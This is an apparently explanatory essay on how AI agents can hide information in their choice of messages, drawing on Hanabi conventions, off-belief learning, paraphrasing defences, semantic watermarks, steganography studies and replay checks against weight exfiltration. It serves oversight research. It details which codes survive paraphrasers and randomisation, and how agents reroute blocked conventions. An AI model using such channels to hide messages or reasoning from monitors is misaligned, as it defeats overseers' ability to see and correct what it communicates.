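Hanabi is a cooperative game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The players build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for each card they place, up to 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. If a played card doesn't fit on a stack, the team loses one of its three lives, and the game ends when all three are gone.

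A hint names one colour or one number and points out every matching card in a partner's hand, as in "your second and fourth cards are red". Each hint uses one of eight tokens, which the players regain mainly by discarding. Bard, Foerster and colleagues calculated in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) that a game allows at most 29 hints, too few to identify all 25 cards the players need.

Players therefore look for a reason behind each hint. Suppose the red stack is empty and a player learns that one of their cards is red. It could be any red card, but the partner used a scarce token to give the hint, so it is probably a red 1, which the player can play now. According to Bard and colleagues, even beginners reason this way in their first game.

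With five cards in the partner's hand, a player has at most ten hints to choose from (five colours and five numbers), so this choice resembles a selector's choice among candidates. Unlike a candidate sentence, though, each hint uses up a token and a turn, and players can also read meaning into a play or a discard. The list of true hints also depends on the hidden cards, whereas the capacity limits for a selector were derived by assuming that its candidates didn't depend on the secret.

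### How much the conventions added

Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents to play Hanabi and separated what a hint literally says from what the choice of hint adds. They estimated the hidden cards in three steps:

1. Count the cards that nobody has yet revealed, and rule out whatever the hints exclude for each hidden card.
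2. Adjust for the other hidden cards, since two players can't both hold the only red 5.
3. Draw thousands of possible hands, work out what the agent would have done with each of them in view, and keep only those that would have led to the move it actually made.

The first two steps use only literal information. The last step requires knowing how the partner chooses. These agents knew this because they shared the same policy (a rule for choosing moves) and the same random seed.

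After comparing the estimates with the real cards, Foerster and colleagues concluded that roughly 40% of the information came through conventions. They also say that the last step leaves 40% less uncertainty, which is a different quantity. For example, if literal information reduces the uncertainty about a card from 4 bits to 2, and conventions then reduce it to 1.2, conventions have removed 40% of the remaining uncertainty but supplied only 0.8 of the 2.8 bits learned, or 29%. The 40% figure is therefore a rough estimate of the conventions' share.

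In one easily spotted convention, a hint of "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner's newest card was playable, whatever its colour. The partner played that card on the next move in over 80% of cases. The hint was always true. With such conventions the agents averaged 24.17 points out of 25.

The agents developed this code with winning as their only reward, although the program did the third step's reasoning for them. Foerster and colleagues also trained agents without that help, and those agents scored 23.6 to 23.9. The researchers report that all the best agents they studied used two colours to mean "play your newest card".

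David Wu, who wrote a rival Hanabi program, looked through some of the games and found most of the hints sensible by human standards. In one game, though, a discard implied that a card in the partner's hand was almost certainly red, which was no use to the partner at the time. This single anecdote suggests that a learned convention can also convey information the task doesn't immediately need.

### Succeeding more often than the hints allow

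The Bayesian method needs the agents' policy, so it doesn't work for people. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, introduced a measure that needs only a record of the game. Each time someone plays a card, a program calculates the probability that the play will fail, given the literal hints and the cards in view. Then:

convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

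In the worked example, hints have shown that a card is red or blue and numbered 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. Eight unseen cards match the hints, and three would fit (one red 2 and two blue 4s). The predicted failure rate is therefore 5/8, or 62.5%. If players in this position failed only 10% of the time, the gap would be 52.5 percentage points.

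Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap approaches zero over many games under three conditions: the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what the game has shown, and the hidden cards affect the partner's choices only through their literal content. The partner's moves are then equally likely under every arrangement of cards that fits the record, so they give no evidence for one arrangement over another. In a simulation of about two million plays that met the conditions, the gap was −0.01 points.

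A gap doesn't measure bits, and it doesn't prove that the players have a code, since a partner who tends to point out playable cards will produce a gap without one. A gap of zero doesn't rule out a code, because a player who plays only cards that are certain to fit will have no gap, however much the partner's choices convey.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) applies the measure to 9,017 plays by 155 people in 425 two-player games from a public website. Judging by literal information, 31.4% of the plays should have failed, but only 5.3% did, a gap of 26.2 percentage points. In a separate collection of 1,858 games from the same website, the gap was 27.6 points, a figure raised somewhat by the absence of low-scoring games.

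They compared the people with five levels of agents trained by off-belief learning, a method explained below. Level 1 learns to take moves almost literally, and each higher level reads more into them. The agents' gaps rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. People had a larger gap than any agent, even though they averaged only 18.5 points per game, compared with 24.2 for level 5.

### Where the extra meaning is

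The gap was largest in the middle of the game for both people and level 5. In level 5's games it rose from 6.8 points in the first five turns to 36.7 about twenty turns in, then fell to around 5 near the end. The agents' actual failure rate hardly changed, even though they took much bigger risks in mid-game, judged by the literal hints. People's gap started higher, at 18.3 points, reached a similar peak and stayed high for longer.

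Three quarters of level 5's gap came from playing a card immediately after a hint about its colour. A colour hint doesn't reveal the number, so 41% of these plays should have failed, but only 0.8% did. People used the same convention and had almost the same gap in this situation, about 41 points.

The biggest difference between people and agents involved hints about a card other than the one played. People sometimes played a card that no hint had pointed to, right after a colour hint about a different card. Based on literal information alone, these plays should have failed 69.6% of the time, but only 5.7% of the 193 plays did. Level 5 almost never made such plays.

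The pattern matches a move that Hanabi players call the finesse. Bard and colleagues describe a version for several players. Alice tells Carol that one of Carol's cards is a 2. Bob can see that it is the red 2, which Carol can't play yet because the red 1 hasn't been played. Bob considers why Alice would give that hint and concludes that he must hold the red 1 himself, probably as his newest card. He plays that card without any hint about it.

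Fukushima and Puphal also tested what happens when agents can't use a convention. They stopped level 5 from playing a card immediately after a colour hint about it, which lowered its score by 2.0 points. The agents made many of the blocked plays a turn later, so the hints had kept their meaning. When the researchers instead blocked eight narrower types of play one at a time, the losses added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight at once lowered the score by 1.84. An overseer who blocks one way of using a hint may therefore find that agents use the same information in another way.

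### Training a receiver to ignore the choice

Agents that learn only by playing with copies of themselves tend to develop codes that nobody else understands. One set of such agents averaged 23.97 points with themselves but only 2.52 with agents from separate runs of the same training, according to Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*. The method they propose removes the reward for an arbitrary code. The fixed listener in the caption game prevented new codes by not learning at all, whereas off-belief learning lets both sides keep improving. It works as follows:

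1. Choose a fixed policy that everyone knows. The usual choice makes legal moves at random.
2. Let this policy play many games, and train a network to guess a player's hidden cards from what the player has seen in them.
3. Train a new agent. Whenever it is about to move, replace its real hand with one that the network considers plausible.
4. Simulate the agent's move and the partner's reply in this imagined game, with the new agent playing both parts, and train on the resulting reward.

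The agent thus learns as if the fixed policy had made every past move, but with the agent and its partner making all the future ones.

For example, suppose a player's oldest card is a red 4, and the partner can point it out by saying "red" or "four". Both hints are true, and neither applies to the newest card, which is playable with probability 0.3. The partner has a habit of saying "red" 90% of the time when the newest card is playable and 20% of the time when it isn't. If the player knows this, Bayes' rule gives:

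P(playable, after "red") = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 = 0.66

P(playable, after "four") = (0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.03 / 0.59 = 0.05

The choice between two true hints has conveyed 0.33 bits about a card that neither of them mentions. Now suppose the player assumes that a coin toss chose the hint:

P(playable, after "red") = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30

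The answer after "four" is also 0.30. The coin's probability appears in every term and cancels, so the player learns only that the oldest card is red or, after "four", that it is a 4. Hu and colleagues proved that this happens with any fixed policy that ignores private information.

In training, the imagined newest card is therefore playable 30% of the time after either hint. A receiver that plays it after "red" gets no more reward than one that plays it after "four", so the receiver doesn't learn the code. The sender then gains nothing by using the code, but it can still earn reward by pointing out useful cards, because the receiver will act on the literal facts.

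### The price of taking hints literally

The table shows average scores from Hu and colleagues and the convention gaps that Fukushima and colleagues measured. The human-like partner is a program trained to imitate how people play.

| Agent | With itself | With a separately trained copy | With a human-like partner | Convention gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only with copies of itself | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 | – |
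| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 | 1.6 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 | 12.4 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 | 16.9 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 | 19.9 |

Taking hints literally lowers level 1's score by about three points out of 25 when it plays with itself. The loss can be greater when no literal message is available. In a small game from the same paper, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. She can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to let him see the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Agents trained in the ordinary way used the light, but about half of them used it to mean "cat" and the rest to mean "dog", so pairs from separate runs scored either 10 or −10. Off-belief agents always gave up the 5 points to show the animal and scored 5.

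Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* that the method also requires a simulator of the task and a lot of computation. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) note in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that because the method discards any habit partners form during play, it prevents useful ones too.

Repeating the procedure brings conventions back. Level 2 uses level 1 as its fixed policy, level 3 uses level 2, and so on. Level 1 has learned to point out cards that its partner can use. Suppose it points to the newest card 60% of the time when that card is playable and 20% of the time when it isn't. Leaving aside what the hint literally reveals, a level 2 receiver who gets this hint raises the probability that the card is playable from 0.30 to 0.18/0.32, or 0.56. It has learned that a hint probably marks a playable card, which human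 beginners also assume. This convention follows from what is useful in the game, so separate training runs arrive at much the same one. Level 4 therefore loses only 0.3 points when it plays with a separately trained copy.

Off-belief learning leaves information in the sender's choices, whereas choosing at random would remove it. When Fukushima and Puphal paired level 1 with agents from higher levels, those agents still had gaps of 8 to 9 points on their own plays, probably because level 1's hints tend to mark playable cards. The method therefore keeps the receiver it trains from reading messages in the sender's choices, but another receiver could learn to read them.

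### Implied meaning and private codes

People also read meaning into word choices in ordinary conversation. If a warehouse worker reports that "some of the boxes have arrived", most listeners conclude that some haven't, because otherwise the worker would have said "all". The philosopher Paul Grice called this inference implicature. Hu and colleagues compare their levels to the Rational Speech Acts framework, which models such inferences mathematically. The model starts with a listener who takes words literally, adds a speaker who chooses words with that listener in mind, and adds a second listener who reasons about the speaker's choice.

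An overseer who knows English and the situation can draw the same conclusion about the boxes, but could not tell from English alone that "red" means "play your newest card". The two cases differ in whether an outsider can work out the meaning without having shared the pair's training.

The Hanabi scores allow a rough test of this. Level 4 and the agents trained only with copies of themselves score about equally well with their usual partners. When paired with a separately trained copy, level 4 keeps nearly all of its score, while the other agents lose about 21 points. Level 4 has a convention gap of almost 20 points, so a large gap can come mostly from meanings that outsiders can work out. But the separately trained copies had the same kind of training as their partners, and an overseer might understand less. Level 4 scores only 16.76 with the human-like partner.

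A convention can also be arbitrary without being secret. The players on the website where Fukushima and Puphal found their games have a published system of conventions, including the finesse, which newcomers can learn and an overseer could read. Pairs who were nearly strangers still had a gap of 22.1 points. Chirra and colleagues gave part of this system, in plain English, to language models that write programs for playing Hanabi, then paired the programs with a bot that follows the same conventions. The average score of Claude Fable 5.1's programs rose from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with itself.

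It isn't always obvious whether a convention is natural or arbitrary. Hayler and colleagues gave the cat-and-dog game to several language models. The natural meaning of "light on" was "cat" according to Gemini 3 Pro's output and "dog" according to GPT-5.2's. If a model's output describes its convention as the obvious one, that is therefore weak evidence that anyone else would understand it.

People can also see meaning where there is little to find. Fukushima and colleagues analysed an earlier study in which 228 people played with three computer partners. Two chose hints by reasoning about what the person would do next, and the third didn't. People took similar risks with all three, playing cards that should have failed about 40% of the time. The cards failed 14% and 18% of the time with the partners that reasoned about intent, and 34% with the one that didn't. An overseer who asks why a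 selector sent one sentence instead of another could likewise infer an intention that wasn't there.

In a selection-only design, the natural fixed policy would be to pick at random from the frozen model's candidates. A receiver trained on that assumption would learn what the sentences say about the situation, but nothing from the selector's preferences. None of these studies tested this, and Hayler and colleagues leave it to future work to combine such methods with language model training. This approach would be harder to apply here than in Hanabi, where the rules fix the literal meaning of every hint. The receiver would also lose what a choice of words ordinarily implies. For example, if the frozen model had written both "some of the boxes have arrived" and "all of the boxes have arrived", the receiver could no longer take the selector's choice of "some" as a sign that boxes were missing.

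## What paraphrasing removes and what it leaves

Off-belief learning changes how the receiver learns. An overseer can also have a separate model, a paraphraser, reword the message before the receiver sees it. This works even when the overseer has no control over how the agents were trained. How much hidden information it removes depends on whether that information is in the message's wording or its meaning.

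### Splitting a message into meaning and wording

Let M be the message and T its meaning. If each message has exactly one meaning, the entropy of the message splits into two parts:

H(M) = H(T) + H(M|T)

H(T) measures how unpredictable a message's meaning is, and H(M|T) measures how unpredictable its wording still is to someone who knows the meaning.

Suppose a frozen model writes 20 candidates telling a warehouse worker that a box is on the top shelf. Each candidate adds one of five details (the box's colour, weight, size, sender or arrival date), and each detail comes in four wordings. If the selector picks every candidate equally often, the split is:

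log2 20 = log2 5 + log2 4, or 4.32 = 2.32 + 2

Now suppose the paraphraser sees only the message, works out its meaning, and writes a new sentence without regard to the original wording. Call the new sentence M′. Once the meaning is fixed, the new wording has nothing to do with the secret S, so the receiver can't learn more from M′ than from the meaning:

I(S; M′) ≤ I(S; T) ≤ H(T)

The paraphraser has removed the two bits carried by the wording and left up to 2.32 bits carried by the meaning. As before, this assumes that the candidates don't depend on the secret.

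The receiver may not need the list of candidates to read what survives paraphrasing. Suppose the frozen model always adds one of the same five details, each equally often. Twenty independent candidates would then include any given detail 98.8% of the time, and a code that assigns one value to each detail would convey about 2.2 bits per message through a perfect paraphraser.

Paraphrasing removes less of the hidden message the more the candidates differ in meaning, from all of it when all twenty say the same thing to none when each says something different. The Werewolf agent's three statements are deliberately different, so paraphrasing would remove little of a message hidden in the choice among them.

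### Copied phrases and dropped details

Real paraphrasers tend to keep some of the original wording. Suppose two of the four wordings of each detail mention the box first and two mention the shelf first. A paraphraser that always keeps this order lets one of the two wording bits through, for a total of 3.32 bits. If it keeps the order 30% of the time and otherwise picks an order at random, the order matches the original 65% of the time, and only 0.07 bits of wording get through. But a receiver that counts the orders across 100 messages about the same yes-or-no secret would still guess the secret correctly more than 99% of the time.

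A paraphraser can change every word of a sentence and still leave the hidden message recoverable. If it always rewrites the same sentence the same way, and never gives two different sentences the same rewrite, the receiver can still tell all twenty candidates apart, so the limit is still 4.32 bits. A receiver that learned its code from the original sentences would misread the rewrites, but it could avoid this by learning from the rewrites instead. To remove the information carried by the wording, the paraphraser has to use one standard sentence for each meaning or choose its wording at random.

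A paraphraser can also merge sentences whose differences in meaning don't matter to the task. If the worker needs to know about the weight, because heavy boxes require a trolley, the paraphraser can delete the other four details, so the receiver gets one of two messages, with or without the weight. If the worker needs only the location, all twenty candidates become "The box is on the top shelf."

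| What the paraphraser does | Messages the receiver can tell apart | Most bits |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces each sentence with its own fixed rewrite | 20 | 4.32 |
| Rewords, but always keeps the order | 10 | 3.32 |
| Rewords without regard to the original wording | 5 | 2.32 |
| Also drops every detail except the weight | 2 | 1 |
| Drops every detail | 1 | 0 |

### Three bits per kilobyte

The usual starting point for research on this defence is an experiment on models that might hide steps of their reasoning in ordinary-looking text. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured how much hidden information such text could still carry after paraphrasing. They didn't wait for a model to learn to hide things. They wrote several hiding programs themselves, which could call on language models as often as they liked, and tested each one in the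 same way:

1. The program answers a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer.
2. A paraphraser rewrites the answer.
3. A decoder tries to recover the bits from the rewritten answer.
4. GPT-4 judges the quality of the answer before and after rewriting.

The questions were 256 general instructions and 254 mathematics problems. To estimate the information, Roger and Greenblatt counted how often the whole string got through. If a program hides n bits and the decoder recovers all of them with probability f, the estimate is:

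C = n − f × log2(1/f) − (1 − f) × log2((2^n − 1)/(1 − f))

With four hidden bits and a success rate of one half, the formula gives 1.05 bits. It counts every failure as a total loss, so it underestimates programs that often get part of the string through. But two other estimates gave similar results.

Some programs hid many bits in an answer before paraphrasing, but almost all of them got fewer than 2 bits per answer through afterwards, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Answers from the open model Llama 2 to the general instructions had about 615 bits of entropy per kilobyte, so about half a percent of that entropy remained usable.

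This result came with conditions. The strongest version of the defence gave the paraphraser both the question and the answer and told it to keep only what was relevant to the question, which is the merging of meanings described above. The defence also penalised answers that looked suspicious, because one program otherwise got more hidden information through. And the paraphraser, usually GPT-3.5 rewriting text from GPT-4, had to be too weak to notice a hidden message and preserve it.

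The figure of 3 bits measures how well these particular programs did, not how much the text could carry. A message of ten sentences is about a kilobyte long. If a selector picks each sentence from twenty candidates with five meanings among them, as in the warehouse example, even a perfect paraphraser would let through up to 23 bits. Roger and Greenblatt recognised that when a text illustrates an abstract idea with an example, a weaker paraphraser may not be able to find another that works as well. Whatever the choice of example conveys will then survive, and selectors often make this kind of choice.

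### Watermarks that depend on meaning

The best evidence that choices of meaning survive paraphrasing comes from watermarks. Those described earlier depend on runs of words, so paraphrasing damages them. Since about 2023, researchers have built watermarks that use a key to select sentences by meaning.

Huo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PMARK*, describe a system that works as follows:

1. The model writes 64 candidates for the next sentence.
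2. A second program converts each candidate into an embedding, a long list of numbers that comes out similar for sentences with similar meanings.
3. The program scores each embedding by how closely it points in a certain direction. It splits the candidates at the median score, and a secret bit decides which half to keep.
4. It repeats this with three more directions, which leaves 16 candidates, then 8, then 4.
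5. It sends one of the last four at random.

A candidate survives each of the four splits with probability ½ and then has a one in four chance of being sent. Its overall probability is (½)^4 × ¼ = 1/64, the same as if the program had picked one of the 64 at random. PMark is therefore distortion-free for each sentence on average over random keys, even though it sorts candidates by meaning.

Huo and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a small change in meaning can move a score. If the original and the rewrite have a cosine similarity of at least 1 − d (1 means that the two embeddings point the same way), the score changes by at most √(2d), so a sentence can lose its mark only if it scored within that distance of the median. But this limit is too loose to be useful. A rewrite with a similarity of 0.9 could move the score by up to 0.45, and in practice most scores lie within 0.08 of zero,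 so experiments are needed to find out whether the mark survives.

In the PMark paper's experiments, two small models (OPT-1.3B and Mistral-7B) continued 500 passages from each of two collections, one of web pages and one of text about books. GPT-3.5 then paraphrased the continuations. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, detection still found PMark's watermark in 95% to 98% of the paraphrased texts, but found that of SynthID-Text, which works on single words, in only 2% to 7%.

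The PMark paper classifies these as sentence-level attacks. Rewriting a whole passage at once disrupts PMark more because the secret bits for each sentence depend on its position. If the rewrite moves the third sentence to the front, the detector compares that sentence with the wrong bits.

*SAMark* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) removes this weakness by using the same rule for every sentence in a text. It again starts with 64 candidates, keeps those on the chosen side of both secret dividing lines, and favours those far from the lines because a rewrite is less likely to push them across. The detector works out the chosen sides by majority vote, so the order of the sentences doesn't matter.

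For this test, GPT-4.1-mini rewrote whole passages after being told to avoid the original words and phrases. The passages came from two models, with 9 billion and 24 billion parameters. The detector found SAMark's watermark in 88% to 90% of the book texts and 73% to 77% of the web texts. PMark's detection rate fell to between 28% and 58%.

Comparing rewrites with and without the instruction to avoid the original words gives a rough measure of how much detection depends on copied phrases. For the 24-billion-parameter model's book texts, the detection rate for KGW, a watermark that makes secretly chosen words more likely, was 64.0% without the instruction and 34.4% with it, so nearly half of the detections had apparently depended on copied wording. SAMark's detection rate fell by only 2.4 percentage points.

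*SEMFIELD* (Gumma, Majumdar and Poria, October 2026) compared fourteen watermarks on 500 news texts. Smaller models did the writing, and a stronger one, Qwen3.8-27B, rewrote each document. The table shows the detection rates after both kinds of whole-text rewriting, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Watermark | What it depends on | After GPT-4.1-mini | After Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemField (two versions) | Meaning | – | 69–76% |
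| SAMark | Meaning | 73–90% | 60–67% |
| PMark | Meaning | 28–58% | 14–23% |
| KGW | Words | 27–46% | 4–11% |
| SynthID-Text | Words | 10–25% | 8–11% |

*Both rewriters had instructions to avoid the original wording. The last column covers texts from two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OPT-1.3B.*

SemField repeatedly picks the candidate sentence that moves the combined embedding of the whole text furthest in a secret direction. Its detection score is the number of standard deviations by which a text exceeds the average for unmarked text. For OPT-1.3B, a rewrite intended to change as many words as possible reduced the average score from 4.42 to 3.09, leaving about 70% of the signal.

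These results show that information in the choice of meaning can get through a paraphraser, but not how much of it a receiver could use. A watermark detector combines evidence from a whole text to answer one yes-or-no question, and it can tolerate several damaged sentences. A receiver that had to read a different part of a message from each sentence would make more errors. The rewriters in these tests also kept all of the meaning, as a user who wants to reuse a text would, and didn't try to drop details the reader didn't need.

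### Hidden messages and paraphrasers

Three studies have tested hidden messages rather than watermarks. Perry, Gupte and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models*, found that messages carried by meaning can survive paraphrasing. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found the same for written reasoning, but telling the paraphraser what to make uniform cut message recovery by 58 to 72 percentage points across three models on one benchmark. Dineen and colleagues found that rewriting cut the accuracy of established communication between agents from 98.8% to 45%. However, three pairs of agents that had a paraphraser from the start reached 75% to 87.5%, compared with 100% without one and 25% by chance.

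If designers add a paraphraser to a selection-only design after training, it may break a convention that the selector and receiver learned without it. If they train both agents with the paraphraser in place, the selector gets no reward for patterns in wording that the paraphraser erases, but it can still be rewarded for patterns in meaning. Training with a paraphraser could therefore favour codes that the paraphraser can't remove. None of these studies trained a selector, so nobody knows how strong this effect would be.

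### Erasing a message or exposing it

An overseer also needs to check whether a paraphraser is working. The obvious test is to paraphrase the messages and see whether the receiver does worse. In a more elaborate version, Anthropic has looked for hidden reasoning by training one copy of a model on original reasoning and another on paraphrased reasoning, then comparing their performance. Anwar and colleagues point out that either result can mislead. If performance doesn't drop, the hidden information may be in the meaning. If it does, the paraphraser may have lost a legitimate step in the reasoning.

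The steganographic gap compares how much a message helps the receiver with how much it helps the sentinel, which doesn't know the code. If paraphrasing reduces that help equally for both, it has probably damaged the open content. If it reduces the help only for the receiver, the original wording probably carried extra information for the receiver.

To compare different tasks, Anwar and colleagues divide the gap by the receiver's improvement:

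normalised gap = 1 − (sentinel's improvement / receiver's improvement)

Suppose a message raises the receiver's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the sentinel's by 10. The gap is 40 points, and the normalised gap is 0.8. A paraphraser can reduce the gap to zero either by erasing the hidden content, so that the receiver also gains only 10 points, or by putting that content into plain words, so that the sentinel also gains 50.

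Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to do the second. They first deliberately trained a model to reason in private terms about a simple task, tracking which side of a coin is up through a series of flips. Reading this reasoning raised the model's own accuracy by 52 points but raised the accuracy of a model without the private terms by only about 4, a normalised gap of 0.92. They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to rewrite the reasoning, rewarding it more for a smaller gap and penalising it whenever the rewrite changed the receiver's answer. The penalty discouraged it from simply erasing the content.

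After training, the gap had almost disappeared. The sentinel could now use the reasoning, and the receiver did about as well as before. A second paraphraser was trained to preserve the receiver's answers but not to reduce the gap. Its paraphrases were much less useful to the sentinel than the first one's, which shows that preserving what the receiver can read isn't enough to make a message clear to others.

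This could be better for an overseer than erasing the message. In the weather example, such a paraphraser would have to turn "The wind is from the west" into a sentence that also states the size of the rival's bid. The overseer could then see what the sender was revealing and block it.

But the experiment was much easier than that, because the coin has only two sides, the private terms stayed the same, and the paraphraser could learn them from feedback on thousands of examples. If a shared key changed the code with every message, the paraphraser would have nothing stable to learn. The overseer must also be able to show the same message to the receiver and the sentinel in a safe setting and see what each does with it.

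Anwar and colleagues also showed how much the gap depends on the task. They scrambled the words, but not the numbers, in worked solutions to test questions. When both readers had to predict the answer, the numbers were enough, so the gap was close to zero. When the readers had to spot remarks that the researchers had planted in the text, the gap was large. Training a paraphraser to reduce the first gap would therefore not train it to expose the remarks.

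The gap also depends on the choice of sentinel. With a weaker model as the sentinel, the gap was sometimes negative, because that model had more to gain from reading reasoning it hadn't written. A paraphraser trained against a poorly matched sentinel could explain things that were never hidden or leave hidden things in place.

### What the receiver loses

A paraphraser that erases can always remove more hidden information by removing more meaning, but the selector's legitimate job is also to choose among meanings. Suppose a candidate's quality depends only on its meaning, and the scores of different meanings are independent and normally distributed. The table shows how the number of meanings that survive paraphrasing limits both the hidden information and the selector's benefit. The quality figures are the average scores of the best of that many options, in standard deviations above a random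 pick.

| Meanings that get through | Most hidden bits | Most quality gained by selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 4.32 | 1.87 |

A selector can't reach both limits in the same row at once, because hiding bits lowers quality. But a paraphraser that limits the channel to one bit by cutting twenty meanings to two also removes more than two thirds of what an honest selector could contribute.

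The loss is smaller if the paraphraser merges only meanings that make no difference to the receiver, but someone must know in advance which differences matter. That is fairly clear for mathematics problems, and in Roger and Greenblatt's experiment the context-aware paraphraser kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 on them. It is harder to say what a good answer to the general instructions needs, and there the judge preferred the answers 8% less often after paraphrasing. Roger and Greenblatt expected a larger loss for poetry and other tasks where the exact wording matters.

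Paraphrasers can also change the facts, as some rewrites did in the experiment by Dineen and colleagues. For instance, the original said that logs were available, but the rewrite said that someone was actively reviewing them. A worker who acts on a false rewrite may do more damage than the hidden message would have. Removing the text altogether does even more harm. When Zhou and May told models to answer without writing out their reasoning, the models' accuracy fell by 20 to 43 points.

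A designer who knows exactly what the receiver needs can avoid some of this loss by fixing the form of the message. In the warehouse, the remaining bit came from the selector's freedom to mention the weight or leave it out. If every message had to state the correct shelf and weight, the worker would lose nothing useful, but the selector would have nothing left to choose. A selector is useful mainly where nobody can write such a form in advance, and in those cases a paraphraser has to preserve some of the selector's choice of meaning.

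## Randomising the choice, or taking it away from the selector

A paraphraser works on the sentence after the selector has picked it. The remedies in this section work on the pick itself.

### Drawing lots among the good candidates

Suppose the selector shortlists the k candidates it scores highest, and a separate program then draws one of them at random, each with probability 1/k. The selector still influences the message, but it no longer determines exactly which sentence is sent.

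This lowers the limit on hidden information from log2 N to log2(N/k) bits. The proof adds one step to Mao and colleagues' argument for an ordinary choice. In that argument, the receiver learns at most H(K|C) − H(K|C, S) bits, where S is the secret, C is the list of candidates and K is the position of the sentence sent, and H(K|C) is at most log2 N.

In an ordinary choice, we know only that the second term, H(K|C, S), isn't negative. Here, the draw has an entropy of log2 k even for someone who knows the list, the secret and the k names. Someone who doesn't know the names is at least as uncertain, so H(K|C, S) is at least log2 k. The receiver therefore learns at most log2 N − log2 k = log2(N/k) bits.

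If the selector names five candidates out of twenty and the system sends one of the five at random, the choice can carry at most 2 bits of a hidden message instead of 4.32. Average quality falls from 1.87 to about 1.21 standard deviations above a random pick, because the system no longer always sends the best candidate.

A designer could also reach 2 bits by having the frozen model write only four candidates, but this would lose more quality (last column of the table).

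| Candidates named, out of 20 | Most hidden bits | Average quality | Best of a shorter list with the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.32 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| 2 | 3.32 | 1.64 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.21 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Quality in standard deviations above a random pick, for independent, normally distributed scores.*

The draw also increases the quality lost by hiding a message. To send two bits that the receiver always reads correctly, the selector has to divide the twenty candidates into four groups of five and name a whole group, including its bad sentences. Average quality then falls by 1.21, to that of a random pick. The loss is only 0.70 when the selector picks the sentence itself. To send one bit, the selector can name the best five of the ten candidates that carry the right bit, so the draw raises the loss from 0.33 to 0.48.

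The random draw also lowers the limit on how often a rare sentence can be sent. Each candidate on the list is sent with probability at most 1/k, so a sentence that the frozen model writes with probability p is sent with probability at most Np/k. With N = 20 and k = 5, gibberish that the model writes once in a million attempts would be sent at most four times in a million messages on average, compared with up to 20 times without the draw.

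The proof requires that the selector always names k candidates and cannot ask for another draw, and that the receiver does not know how the draw came out. Suppose the selector names two of four sentences, in order, and a coin decides between them. The limit is one bit. But if the receiver knows that the coin chose the first, it knows that the sentence it receives is the one the selector put first. That could be any of the four, so the limit goes back up to two bits.

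### Overruling the selector some of the time

Alternatively, the selector can pick a sentence as usual, and a separate program can replace it, with probability q, with a random candidate from the whole list of N. Each message then carries at most (1 − q) × log2 N hidden bits on average. Even if the receiver knew which messages the program had replaced, those messages would carry nothing, and each of the others would carry at most log2 N bits. A receiver without this knowledge can't do better.

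With twenty candidates and q at one half, the limit is 2.16 bits and the average quality is 0.93. A receiver who can't tell which messages are replacements gets even less. Let e = q(N − 1)/N be the probability that the random draw changes the sentence, and h(e) the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability e. The exact capacity is then:

log2 N − h(e) − e × log2(N − 1)

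This comes to 1.31 bits. Drawing from the selector's top eight candidates gives almost the same result, with a limit of 1.32 bits and an average quality of 0.93. Its one advantage is that it never sends any of the worst twelve candidates, whereas overruling the selector half the time sends one of them in 30% of messages.

Neither method closes the channel until the choice is completely random. Suppose the program replaces the selector's choice with a random one nine times out of ten, which leaves an average quality of only 0.19. In the selector's code, half the candidates mean that the supervisor is out and the other half mean that the supervisor is in. The receiver reads the right answer in 1/10 + 9/10 × 1/2, or 55%, of messages. This signal is as strong as the slight preference for mentioning the colour first, which revealed the secret 84% of the time after 100 messages. A designer who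 wants no leak has to draw at random from all twenty candidates every time, which leaves no reason to train a selector.

Randomising works best against long secrets. Halving the channel's capacity doubles the time needed to send a large file, but the agents can still send a single yes-or-no fact if they exchange enough messages about it.

### Replaying the choice

A system can also let the selector send the best sentence every time and check afterwards that it did. If the designers fix the frozen model, the scoring rule and the random seed before each message, and log them with the situation, only one sentence is correct. A verifier can recompute it with its own copies of the programs, and any other sentence is a sign that something interfered with the choice.

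Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed a system of this kind against a different threat. They assume that an attacker controls the servers that run a language model and tries to smuggle out the model's weights inside its answers to users. The defence works as follows:

1. A trusted log records every prompt, answer and seed, along with the version of the model and its code.
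2. A separate verification server takes a random sample of the logged answers and runs each one through a trusted copy of the model.
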